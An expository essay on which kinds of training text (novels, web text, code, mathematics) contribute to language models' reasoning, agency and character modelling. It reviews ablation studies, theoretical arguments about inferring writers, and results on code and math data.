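# What training text contributes to the reasoning, agency and character modelling of language models

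## How models learn from text, and what it means for a text to contribute

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text. Developers build one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on a large collection of writing called a corpus. The corpora used for chatbots and coding assistants mix web pages, scientific papers, computer code, encyclopedias, books and online discussion. The trained models can solve mathematics problems, carry out tasks over many steps and write in the voice of an invented person. It is much less clear which parts of the corpus supply which of these abilities, or how to show that a given part supplies one.

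### Prediction and loss

Before training, a program cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could follow. Take a made-up passage: "Anna put the key in the drawer and went out. Tom moved it to the shelf. Anna came back and looked for the key in the ..." Suppose the next word is "drawer". A model that gave "drawer" a probability of 0.6 incurs a penalty of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. A model that gave it only 0.1 incurs 2.30. The loss is the average of these penalties over all N tokens, and lower is better:

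L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

In this formula, uᵢ is the actual next token, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ is the set of parameters. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used the same objective, written as a sum to maximise, for the first GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018 and which they described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. After each batch of text, gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch.

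The training loss has no term for truth, logic or personality, and a token from a romance novel counts as much as one from a physics paper. If a text teaches a model to reason, it does so because a change in the parameters that made the text easier to predict also proved useful elsewhere.

Prediction of this sort is much older than neural networks. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace it to Claude Shannon's 1948 communication theory and illustrate it with "Call me Ishmael". Early models counted how often "me" followed "Call" in a collection of writing, and how often "Ishmael" followed "me". These counts were little help with a sequence that never occurred in the collection. Neural networks can handle new sequences, which makes the origin of their abilities hard to identify, because a model may pass a test thanks to training text that looks nothing like the test.

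### The stages of training

Training now usually runs in three stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so their figures can serve as an example.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The Olmo 3 models were trained to predict each next token in as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text, which might come from a recipe, a court report or a Python file. Mid-training continues the same prediction on a smaller, selected mixture, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, in which mathematics problems with fully worked solutions are more common. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the preceding Olmo generation, had already reported that introducing specialised text late in training improved results on many tests. Olmo 3 also had a short extra stage on long documents. Post-training then turns the text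 predictor into an assistant or agent. For instance, developers show the model requests paired with good replies, and later use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers.

The boundaries between training stages are blurry. About 8% of the Olmo 3 mid-training mixture consists of "thinking traces", step-by-step solutions of the kind developers otherwise use in post-training, and another 6% consists of instructions with replies. Ettinger and colleagues kept such material out of pretraining, partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on test results and could distort comparisons between other sources. A text's share of the tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes.

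### What a corpus holds

Web pages made up 76.1% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining mixture. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6%, code 6.9%, web pages with mathematical content 2.6%, scientific papers in LaTeX 0.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Novels and forums are not listed separately, so any in the corpus are counted within the larger categories.

This mixture differs considerably from a random sample of the internet. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and filtered out spam, adult content, other languages and duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. To set the proportions, they trained many small models on different mixtures, measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to test questions, and calculated which mixture should do best. The resulting mixture gave science and software far more weight than they had in the unadjusted pool,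 and the team repeated its code files about three times on average. The selection relied mainly on tests of mathematics, code and factual knowledge, so a developer who cared mainly about dialogue in fiction might have ended up with a rather different corpus.

Labels such as "web page" are also a poor guide to the kind of writing they cover. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, on features such as conflict and focalization (the degree to which a passage filters events through one character's perspective). Reddit and the old books of Project Gutenberg scored high on both features, and Wikipedia scored low. Deleting the books from a corpus would therefore still leave plenty of stories in it. Reddit passages also differed from one another slightly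 more than passages in the sample as a whole. The sample deliberately over-represents narrative, so it can't be used to estimate how much of Dolma is storytelling, and the team didn't train models to test what effect the stories have.

Surveys of training text depend on open data. *OLMo* (2024) noted that developers often withhold the pretraining corpus even when they release the model. Direct evidence about what text contributes comes mostly from open models, many of which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

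### Reasoning, agency and character modelling

Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that the question does not give. Working out when a traveller arrives after two train connections is reasoning, and recalling the capital of Peru is not. If a model's training text included the worked solution to a reasoning question, the model may only be reproducing it. Ettinger and colleagues screened their mid-training text for test material to reduce this problem.

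Agency here means choosing actions over several steps to reach a goal. A model shows agency when it runs a program, reads the error message, edits the file and runs the program again. This definition covers only behaviour, not whether the model has experiences. Johnson and colleagues instead use the word for how a passage presents its characters as having perspectives, feelings and conflicts. A corpus could contain many such passages but very few records of anyone completing a task.

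Character modelling means keeping track of who a person in a text is, what they know and want, and how they would speak or act. Predicting that Anna will look in the drawer draws on one part of it, theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, including beliefs one knows to be false.

For all of these abilities, a model's capability, meaning what it can do when prompted well, may differ from its disposition, meaning what it tends to do. A freshly pretrained model given a bare arithmetic question may continue with more questions, as a worksheet would, but may produce the answer if the same question appears inside a solved exam paper. It has the capability in both cases. Similarly, a model may be able to write a convincing liar while tending, as an assistant, to answer honestly. Pretraining text could supply the capability while post-training sets the disposition,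 in which case anyone judging by default behaviour would credit the wrong stage. Developers run into this problem in practice. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, gave some of their mid-trained models a quick round of post-training before judging a data mixture, to check that its benefits carried over.

### Four senses of "contributes"

The claim that novels contribute to character modelling could mean that they are necessary, so a model trained without them lacks the ability, or that they are sufficient, so a model trained on nothing else acquires it. It could also mean that novels are efficient, so a model reaches a given level with fewer tokens of novels than of other text. A further question is substitutability, or whether other text, such as film scripts or forum arguments, would have done as well.

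Novels may be sufficient to teach a model something without being necessary. If forum threads teach the same thing, an experimenter who removes the novels will see no change, even if the model had learned from them. Whether a text is necessary depends on what else is in the corpus, and probably on the corpus's size, since a model trained on a trillion tokens of other text has more chances to learn the same thing elsewhere.

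A retraining of BERT, a Google model that originally learned from novels and Wikipedia, shows why it is difficult to isolate what a text contributes. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) trained a version on Wikipedia alone because the novels were no longer publicly available. This version came within 0.6 points of the original on six of eight language tests. It fell 3.4 points behind on a test of grammatical judgement and 3.6 points behind on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. Wikipedia alone therefore looks adequate for the six tests. But the researchers also changed the procedure for hiding words and trained for 4 million updates, and either choice could have made up for the missing text. None of the eight tests measures character modelling.

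### Replacing what was removed

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one ingredient, retrains the model and compares the results. The outcome depends heavily on what, if anything, replaces the removed ingredient. All numbers in the following example are invented. A corpus holds 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them from novels. Researchers train three models and test each on arithmetic and on what characters in stories believe.

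| Training run (invented figures) | Tokens | Story test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 100 billion | 70% | 50% |
| Novels removed, nothing added | 90 billion | 64% | 49% |
| Novels removed, new web pages added | 100 billion | 68% | 53% |

Removing the novels without replacing them lowers the model's score by 6 points on the story test and 1 point in arithmetic, which suggests that novels help with both, but that model also saw less text overall. When new web pages replace the novels, the model scores only 2 points lower on the story test than the model trained with the novels, and 3 points higher in arithmetic.

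Both comparisons are sound, but they suit different purposes. A developer who must delete the novels without replacing them should expect to lose the 6 points. Someone who wants to know whether novels have a special value needs the run that keeps the token count fixed, and its result holds only for the chosen replacement. If the researchers had used forum threads instead and the model had scored 70% on the story test, novels would count as replaceable for that ability.

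Experiments differ in what they compare a text against, sometimes within one paper. To choose mid-training text, Ettinger and colleagues ran short trials in which a partly trained model continued on 5 billion tokens of a candidate text and 5 billion tokens of web pages. They usually compared it with a model that continued on 10 billion tokens of web pages alone. Against that baseline, multiple-choice questions that another model had written from Reddit discussions added 3 points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Mathematical text added up to 38.2 points on a set of school word problems, but the team measured that gain against the model before the extra training. It therefore includes any improvement that further training on ordinary web pages would have brought, and the two figures can't show how much more valuable mathematical text is. Roland and So, who retrained BERT with and without novels,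 held both models to 2 billion words.

### How novels came into it

Researchers in Toronto and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered BookCorpus, a collection of novels later used to train language models, in the mid-2010s for a system that matched film dialogue to sentences in the corresponding books. They took free, self-published books of at least 20,000 words from the website Smashwords. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) examined a copy and found 7,185 different books among the 11,038 originally reported. Romance accounted for 26.1% of the files and fantasy for 13.6%. The literature that early language models learned from was therefore largely amateur genre fiction.

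Radford and colleagues chose this collection for the first GPT because it contained long stretches of continuous text, from which a model could learn to use information from much earlier in a passage. They contrasted it with a corpus of similar size whose sentences were shuffled. Their reason applies equally to memoirs or histories. After further training on labelled examples, GPT beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks, with a gain of 8.9 points on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story. These results don't show that the novels caused the improvement, because the earlier systems had different designs and the comparison included no GPT trained on other text.

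Later in 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) changed the prediction task so that the model had to recover a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens, using the words on both sides. Its training corpus kept the novels, at 800 million words, and added 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, again using whole documents rather than shuffled sentences. Fiction went from the entire corpus to about a quarter of it within a year. Wikipedia's share has since shrunk far more. Olmo 3 has 2.5 billion encyclopedic tokens, roughly as much text as BERT took from Wikipedia, and they make up 0.04% of the mixture.

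Novels nevertheless stayed in many later corpora. Roland and So attribute this to a common but "mostly unexamined" belief among engineers that the language of fiction is rich enough to cover every kind of social situation.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have since approached the question in several ways, which suit different parts of it:

- Theoretical arguments address why predicting a kind of text might require an ability in the first place. They cannot establish that any actual model acquired it.
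- Ablations test necessity. When researchers replace the missing tokens, they can also test efficiency and substitutability.
- Restricted corpora, in which a model sees only one kind of text, test sufficiency.
- Tracing methods, such as influence functions, estimate which training documents most affected a particular answer from a finished model.
- Behavioural tests establish whether an ability is present and how easily it breaks down. Without information about the corpus, they leave its origin open.
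- Changes made after pretraining help to separate capability from disposition: if a little later training brings out an ability, much of the groundwork was probably already there.

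## Theoretical reasons why text might teach reasoning, agency and character

The claim that a kind of text teaches an ability depends on two others. The first is that a model with the ability predicts the text better, and so has a lower loss, than a model without it. The second is that training produces the ability itself rather than a simpler trick that could give the same predictions. Theorists have made a fairly good case for the first, but the second is hard to settle without an experiment.

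### Predicting a text by inferring its writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the fact that people wrote most of the text in a corpus, each with some beliefs and some purpose. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Writers differ in what they believe and want, and the differences affect their words.
2. A document usually has one writer, so its early words carry information about its later ones.
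3. A model that estimates the writer's beliefs and aims from the early words will predict the later words better.
4. Training leads the model to form such estimates and to use them.

A small invented case shows the gain in prediction. A corpus has two narrators, who are equally common. At each word the gloomy narrator picks a gloomy word with probability 0.8, and the cheerful narrator does so with probability 0.2. A new passage opens with two gloomy words. The gloomy narrator opens this way with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the cheerful one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the gloomy narrator is writing is

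(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.94

and the next word is gloomy with probability 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76. A model that ignored the narrator would say 0.5, the overall rate of gloomy words. Its average loss at this point would be 0.69, against 0.55 for the model that had worked out who was probably writing. Nobody labelled the narrators, so the pressure to tell them apart comes entirely from prediction.

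However, a model could make the same prediction without representing a narrator. In this corpus 34% of passages open with two gloomy words and 26% with three, and 26/34 is also 0.76. Counting how often each opening occurs therefore works as well as inference for short passages. It fails for longer ones, because there are over a million possible patterns of 20 gloomy or cheerful words, and most of them will never appear in the training text. A running tally still works, since each gloomy word multiplies the odds on the gloomy narrator by four and each cheerful word divides them by four. Training should therefore favour learning the tally. Whether the tally represents a person is less clear, because a cheerful person writing about a funeral would also use gloomy words.

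*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Persona and situation together predict what the speaker does. On this definition, a model can separate persona from situation only if it sees the same person in several situations. A long novel or a forum user's collected posts would allow that, but a single anonymous web page usually would not.

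The premise that most needs testing is that training produces estimates of the writer. Andreas tested it in a toy world made of propositions such as "cats are mammals". He imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without labelling their authors and trained a small network to predict the text.

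When the network wrote articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and the rest only an O-type author, close to the mixture in the encyclopedia. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity at the fifth token with 98% accuracy on new articles. Andreas then started the network in the average internal state from A-type articles, and it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. This intervention tests whether the network uses information about the author, since it could carry that information without using it.

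Prediction alone can therefore lead a network to identify hidden authors, at least when there are only three kinds and each amounts to a list of facts. These authors had no goals, so Andreas adds goals using the belief-desire-intention model of action, in which an agent forms intentions from its beliefs about the world and its preferences among future states, then acts on them. Writing a sentence is one such action. A corpus contains the sentence but not the beliefs and desires behind it, so a model has to infer them from the sentence. Andreas acknowledges that this is a simplification, because people write some text with no particular message in mind and machines generate some of it.

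He also reviews experiments on natural text. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activity of a single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing the unit at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

The evidence on goals is weaker. Lin, Hilton and Evans asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports that about 38% of the answers were truthful after an ordinary prompt, 58% after a prompt that introduced a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed the answers, so the models could answer more truthfully than they did by default. But the Professor Smith prompt both described the professor's aims and gave examples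 of truthful answers, so it is unclear how much the description of the aims contributed.

### Inferring an agent and being one

A model can estimate that a narrator is gloomy without being gloomy itself. If it gives the gloomy narrator a probability of 0.94, that estimate would collapse if the next ten words were cheerful. The encyclopedia network contradicts itself from one article to the next, and Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, even though he could make it write like an A-type author. Some writers on AI call such a model a simulator and compare it to the laws of physics, which govern how a mouse searches for food but do not feel hunger themselves.

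Pretraining gives the model no practice in pursuing goals of its own. It scores each prediction against text that already exists, and the prediction has no effect on the text that follows. A model therefore gains nothing during pretraining by steering events towards an outcome, even towards text that is easier to predict. The people in the corpus also make mistakes and give up, so a model that predicts them more accurately is not necessarily better at reaching goals.

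The difference shrinks when somebody uses the model to write. A human narrator is gloomy or cheerful before the first word, whereas the model starts by giving a gloomy and a cheerful narrator equal probability. Half the time it picks a gloomy first word, after which it gives the gloomy narrator a probability of 0.8 and picks a second gloomy word with probability 0.68. If it does, the probability of a third is 0.76. Within a few words, the model is probably writing as one narrator, selected by chance. Under the hypothesis described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the assistant that users meet is such a character, which post-training assembles from fragments of many speakers.

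Suppose the character is a programmer repairing code, and a developer connects the model to a computer that runs the programmer's commands and returns the results. The combined system then shows agency in the behavioural sense. How well it does depends partly on whether the corpus included examples of people acting, seeing what happened and acting again. Such examples are common in long threads about a broken printer but rare in encyclopedia articles. Andreas's argument therefore gives more reason to expect agency from training on some kinds of text than on others, although he does not rank them.

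### Why intermediate steps help

Inferring the writer does not explain why a model should do better when it works through a problem in steps. The steps bring in no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit to the way documents divide up what there is to know:

1. A document covers a few closely related facts, and facts that appear together tend to affect one another strongly.
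2. Distant facts rarely appear together, so a model cannot learn directly how one bears on the other.
3. Documents overlap, so a chain of relations that the model has learned well connects the distant facts.
4. The model can write out the links of the chain before it answers.

Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. A Wikipedia page on a country usually names its capital, and a page on a city usually describes its climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then draw on what it learned from pages about Paris.

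The same point has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that A is known, C is the thing to predict and B lies between them. The rules of probability give

P(C|A) = Σ P(B, C|A) = Σ P(C|A, B) P(B|A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. If A affects C only through B, then P(C|A, B) equals P(C|B), and so

P(C|A) = Σ P(C|B) P(B|A)

Both quantities on the right concern neighbouring facts, which a model can learn from documents that never mention A and C together.

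In an invented example, weather reports mention snow and whether a mountain pass is closed, and a depot's log mentions the pass and whether deliveries are late. No document mentions snow and late deliveries together. After snow, the pass closes with probability 0.7. Deliveries are late with probability 0.9 when the pass is closed and 0.2 when it is open, so the probability of a late delivery after snow is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. If it snows on one night in ten and the pass closes on 5% of the other nights, deliveries are late 28% of the time overall. A model trained on these documents that answered directly might well give 28% as the probability of a late delivery after snow, instead of 69%.

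The calculation assumes that snow affects deliveries only through the pass. If snow also slows lorries on the open road, so that deliveries are late half the time even when the pass is open, the right answer is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.78. Intermediate steps that leave out part of the connection can lead a model to a confident wrong answer.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps help in a simple case, a chain of variables where the model is trained only on neighbouring pairs. They assumed a training penalty that pulls every estimate towards a uniform guess. For two variables that never appear together, the model's direct answer is exactly that guess. An answer that goes through the variables in between gives some weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the true probability and the rest to the uniform guess, so its average error is 1 − λ times that of the direct answer.

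For a more realistic test, they built ten artificial networks, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and could influence others. They generated a million short texts from each network, listing variables and their values in forms such as "X42=1", and trained a small model from scratch on each set. In the main condition, each text listed only variables from one neighbourhood of the network. One control used neighbourhoods from a different network, so the variables that appeared together were often unrelated. Another listed nearly all the variables in every text. In every condition, the researchers kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from appearing together in the training texts, then tested the model on those pairs.

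The model either answered immediately or first wrote down other variables it chose. The table gives the squared error of its immediate answers on strongly related pairs that the researchers had not withheld. It also gives the share of its written-out steps that captured all of the known variable's influence on the target.

| Training texts | Error of immediate answers, pairs not withheld | Steps that captured the whole influence | Did steps help on withheld pairs? |
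|---|---|---|---|
| Right neighbourhoods | 0.003 to 0.004 | 70% | Yes |
| Wrong neighbourhoods | 0.052 to 0.056 | 34% | No |
| Nearly all variables | 0.013 | 69% | Not substantially |

For pairs that the model trained on the right neighbourhoods had seen together, steps added little because its immediate answers were already almost perfect. On the withheld pairs, the steps it chose itself worked about as well as an ideal set from the researchers. Irrelevant steps did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from writing more before the answer. With the right neighbourhoods and steps, the model matched the true probabilities closely after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw nearly all the variables, including the pairs withheld from the first model, and answered immediately needed over three times as much training to do as well.

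These results are strong evidence that overlapping local documents can make intermediate steps useful, but weaker evidence about why a model would take those steps. Every training text in the experiment was a list of variables with the target named at the start, so a model that wrote down intermediate variables was continuing in the usual format. Ordinary writing often goes straight from a question to its answer. A model trained on it may also need examples of people working things out, which mathematics solutions and detailed forum replies seem more likely to supply than news reports.

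Prystawski and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple worlds of separate variables and leave abstract principles for later work. They also did not measure how far natural corpora have the structure their account requires. If natural corpora do have it, no single genre accounts for a piece of reasoning, and removing one kind of document would do harm only where it supplied a link that no other document contained.

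### What novels might concentrate

Elkins (2026) makes a more specific argument for fiction in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*. She argues that models need examples of how people's inner states lead to actions, and how those actions lead to social consequences. She proposes that novels contain these examples more densely than most other text, which would make them efficient training material.

A novel may show how a character's jealousy leads to a rash letter, the letter to a broken engagement, and the broken engagement to somebody else's resentment, while much other writing reports only that the engagement ended. Novels also give their characters different and incomplete information. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth misjudges both Darcy and Wickham until Darcy's letter makes her reinterpret what she has seen. Elkins thinks that sequences like this provide unusually dense examples of people revising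 their beliefs, whereas nonfiction often presents only the conclusion. She adds that characters frequently mean more than they say, and that a novel can show a character's thoughts alongside their words.

All of this affects prediction, because what Elizabeth says before the letter depends on what she doesn't yet know. But the incentive to learn it may be small. Suppose that in a novel of 100,000 tokens, keeping track of who knows what raises the probability of the correct token from 0.3 to 0.6 in 200 places. The loss falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, at each of those places, but by only about 0.0014 per token when averaged over the whole novel. A model will probably learn spelling, grammar and common phrases first, since they affect far more tokens. If Elkins is right about density, novels would strengthen an incentive that is weak in almost all text.

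Density is also the least well supported part of her argument. She offers it as a proposal and supports it indirectly, with evidence that developers went to great lengths to get books. Court records from a copyright case against Meta, which makes the Llama models, include an internal exchange describing books as "actually more important than web data". Meta used material from LibGen, a collection of pirated books, although its staff had called the plan a medium-high legal risk. OpenAI gave two undisclosed book collections 8% each of the GPT-3 training mixture, a larger share than their size alone would have given them.

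Elkins cautions that the record does not establish which genres or properties made the books valuable, or whether fiction in particular improved the models at all. About two-thirds of the titles in Books3, one of the collections that Meta used, are nonfiction. Developers may have wanted long continuous passages, as Radford and colleagues did for the first GPT, or just more edited prose. Elkins doubts that good prose was the attraction, because older books out of copyright could have supplied it at much less legal risk, though she allows that those books may have been too few or too dated.

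A further difficulty is the paradox in Elkins's title, that models trained on thousands of novels still struggle, in her assessment, to write compelling long fiction. If they had learned how motives and misunderstandings drive a story, one might expect their own stories to show it. Elkins attributes the weakness to the way a model normally commits to its words in order, without going back to change an early scene once it knows the ending. Default settings and generic prompts may also hide what a model can do. Preliminary results from her laboratory support this, since the same model wrote markedly different novels under different working methods. A model's failure to write good novels is therefore only weak evidence that it learned little from those it was trained on.

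### People who exist only on the page

Another argument for fiction is that it builds its characters "from scratch", as Roland and So observe, whereas news reports refer to people who already exist. A model predicting a report about a famous politician can draw on thousands of other documents about her. For a new character, the argument goes, the model has to assemble a person from the novel alone.

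*The Rise of Fictionality* (Gallagher, 2006) explains how this kind of character became normal. In the early eighteenth century, readers generally took a believable story about a named person as a claim about somebody real. Daniel Defoe insisted in 1720 that Robinson Crusoe's story was historically accurate. By 1742, Henry Fielding was telling readers that his characters represented types of people, not individuals. Novels came to be, in Gallagher's phrase, "about nobody in particular". She traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that poetry shows what a certain kind of person would probably say or do, with the name added afterwards. A language model has to predict something close to this, although Gallagher was writing about human readers.

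A model can start from nothing with a real person too, and the argument's weak point is that it assumes otherwise. The training loss is computed the same way for real and invented strangers. A forum user who describes a quarrel with a sister is as unfamiliar to the model as the heroine of a new novel, and the model has only the post to go on. Some fictional characters are also very familiar. Sherlock Holmes appears in so many reviews, summaries and imitations that a model could predict much of what he does from memory.

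Novelists do not start entirely from nothing either. Roland and So note Gallagher's point that a character's name already suggests region, class, gender or family history. A model could therefore predict a good deal from the type and learn little about the individual. Gallagher also recounts how a critic called Lovelace, the villain of Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa*, improbably wicked. Richardson defended him with details of his particular circumstances, which reduced the class of comparable young men almost to one. A model would need those details to predict Lovelace well, but the stereotype may be enough to predict a stock romance hero, and romance was the largest genre in the novels used for early language models.

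The literary theorist James Phelan puts more weight on characters' aims. In Roland and So's account of his work, readers treat characters as "autonomous somebodies acting in pursuit of their own ends", while remaining aware that an author invented them for a purpose. This seems to fit agency better than Gallagher's nobodies, since it makes goals central. But the author's purposes also shape what characters do. A villain may overlook an obvious clue because the author needs the detective to win. A model that predicts the oversight has learned something about plots, but it could be wrong if it predicted the same behaviour from real criminals.

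### The case for ordinary web text

Elkins concedes that other writing shares many of these patterns. Diplomatic letters rely on subtext, scientific papers record the correction of errors, and ethnographies describe complex social relations. Everyday web text contains many more examples. Someone asking for advice may explain what they felt, what they did about it and how their partner reacted, and the replies speculate about what the partner knew. Reddit's high scores for conflict and perspective in Johnson and colleagues' survey are consistent with this.

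Invention also appears outside novels. *Fictionality as Rhetoric* treats fictionality as a quality of an act of communication rather than of the things it refers to. One of its examples is a joke that listeners take for a true anecdote until the punchline. By that standard, hypothetical cases and tall stories in a comment thread also count as fiction.

The number of useful examples a source supplies depends on the amount of text as well as the density of examples in it. If novels contained ten times as many useful examples per token as web pages, but the corpus had fifty times as much web text as novel text, the web pages would still supply five times as many examples in total. A model might then not need novels, even though they would be the more efficient source.

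It is less clear that web text can substitute for novel-length fiction. Elkins points out that a novel can follow several people for hundreds of pages while each misunderstands the others, and can show the reader their private thoughts. Biographies are often as long but tend to favour one person's perspective, and forum threads are usually much shorter. If novels teach something that other text does not, it may be how to keep track of many minds over a long text. A test based on a three-sentence story about a key in a drawer could not show whether a model had learned this.

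## Training with and without code, mathematics and artificial sequences

If intermediate steps let a model connect facts that never appeared together in its training data, then text that spells out such steps should be good training for reasoning. Computer code is an obvious candidate because a program lists its operations in order, names their results and refers back to those names later. A mathematical derivation does much the same. Researchers have tested the idea by changing the amount of code or mathematics in a model's pretraining data. They have also tried artificial sequences, which have structure but no subject matter.

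### Code in place of ordinary text

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models to find out what code contributes to tasks other than programming. They removed code from their ordinary text by dropping the code-sharing site GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange, leaving web pages, books, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles.

The simplest experiment used six models of 470 million parameters, each trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens. The share of code was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and ordinary text made up the rest, so more code meant less text. The models were tested on 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, including question answering, sentence completion and judging whether one statement follows from another. Some of these probably need few intermediate steps.

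The model with 25% code did best, scoring 3.4% above the model with none. This is a relative gain, so a score of 50 would become 51.7. Performance stayed steady up to 75% code and then fell sharply, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the one trained without code. Scores on factual knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%.

The gains were larger when code came first. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens of text with a little code mixed in, beat a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone by 8.8%. A model trained on half code and half text throughout gained only 3.2%. However, the comparison didn't include a text-only model trained in two separate runs, so the two-part schedule may account for some of the 8.8%. At 2.8 billion parameters, too, the models that moved on to text did better on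 language tasks than the half-and-half model.

Code also helped at the end of training. Training on a final 40 billion tokens of high-quality material raised the reasoning score by 3.6% when a fifth of the material was code, but did not raise it when the material contained no code.

The kind of code mattered too. Aryabumi and colleagues used a model trained only on GitHub code as a baseline, then replaced some of the code with other material while keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. Replacing 20% of the code with web-page markup raised the reasoning score by 2.8%. Replacing 15% with programming discussions and notebooks, which mix code with explanation, raised it by 6.3%. Replacing 10% with machine-generated Python problems that had passed a formal check raised it by 9%.

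### Programs with and without explanations

The gain from discussions and notebooks may come partly from the prose around the programs. Before training, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, sorted a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains and separated standalone programs, stripped of comments and explanations, from text that mixes code with prose. A web page with a worked finance problem and snippets of code would count as mixed text. They then removed only the standalone programs and sampled everything else more often to keep the number of training tokens the same.

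The main models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. According to the training details, each model trained for 24,000 steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. If each sequence held 4,096 tokens, a common length, each model saw about 200 billion tokens, a small part of the corpus.

The model trained on the standalone programs scored on average 14.38% lower on mathematics than the model trained without them. Its score was 22.64% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, but almost the same on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Removing the mathematical text lowered scores far more. In a version with 32 experts, accuracy fell from 26.4% to 7.0% on a selection of MATH problems and from 54.6% to 25.3% on GSM8K. Mathematical text also raised scores on one competitive programming test by 37.11%, but lowered them by 17.30% on a test of working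 out what a program does.

The researchers repeated the comparison with four other models. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with and without the standalone programs in its training text.

| Model | MATH (selection) | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 22.8 → 25.6 | 27.0 → 29.6 | 4.2 → 0.6 |
| 5 billion parameters | 38.0 → 45.4 | 64.6 → 63.1 | 15.6 → 12.9 |
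| 16 experts | 24.0 → 27.0 | 46.4 → 49.7 | 14.2 → 10.8 |
| 32 experts | 26.4 → 33.6 | 54.6 → 56.5 | 10.2 → 9.3 |

Removing the programs improved the scores of all four models on MATH and three of them on GSM8K, but lowered all four scores on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. In the main comparison, by contrast, the model trained with the programs scored 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench. The evidence that code worsens performance on the hardest mathematics is therefore rather shaky, although the evidence from MATH is consistent.

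These results narrow the earlier claim about code but don't overturn it. In Aryabumi and colleagues' experiments, code replaced general prose. Zhao, Fang and colleagues instead removed the programs and gave the freed tokens to every other domain, including mathematics. If programs made up 20% of a corpus and mathematics 10%, removing the programs would raise mathematics to 12.5%. The better mathematics scores may come from that extra mathematics, as the researchers suggest. Code could be more useful than general prose but less useful than mathematics.

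The models trained without code also differed in how well they could program. The text-only model of Aryabumi and colleagues scored zero on programming tests. The 32-expert model trained without standalone programs still solved 17.7% of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 47.0% for the model trained with them. It had evidently learned some programming from the mixed text. The later experiment therefore measures what standalone programs add to training text that already includes programs with explanations.

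Zhao, Fang and colleagues go further and propose that code accompanied by explanations, rather than code itself, produced much of the earlier gain. But they kept the mixed text in both models, so they did not test this directly. The 6.3% gain from discussions and notebooks fits their proposal, but the 9% gain from checked Python problems fits it only if the wording of the problems mattered more than the programs that solve them. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tries to separate the useful properties of code in a different way, by fine-tuning models on matched instructions in prose and in ten programming languages. Because it starts from pretrained models, it can't show which pretraining text gave them their abilities.

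A further experiment gives better evidence that layout and explicit steps matter. Zhao, Fang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text and ran it on their mathematics data. It picked out solutions with indented lines, explicit subgoals and more steps. One example states a divisibility problem, reduces it in labelled steps and ends with a check. The researchers replaced some of the other mathematics with these solutions, keeping the total amount the same.

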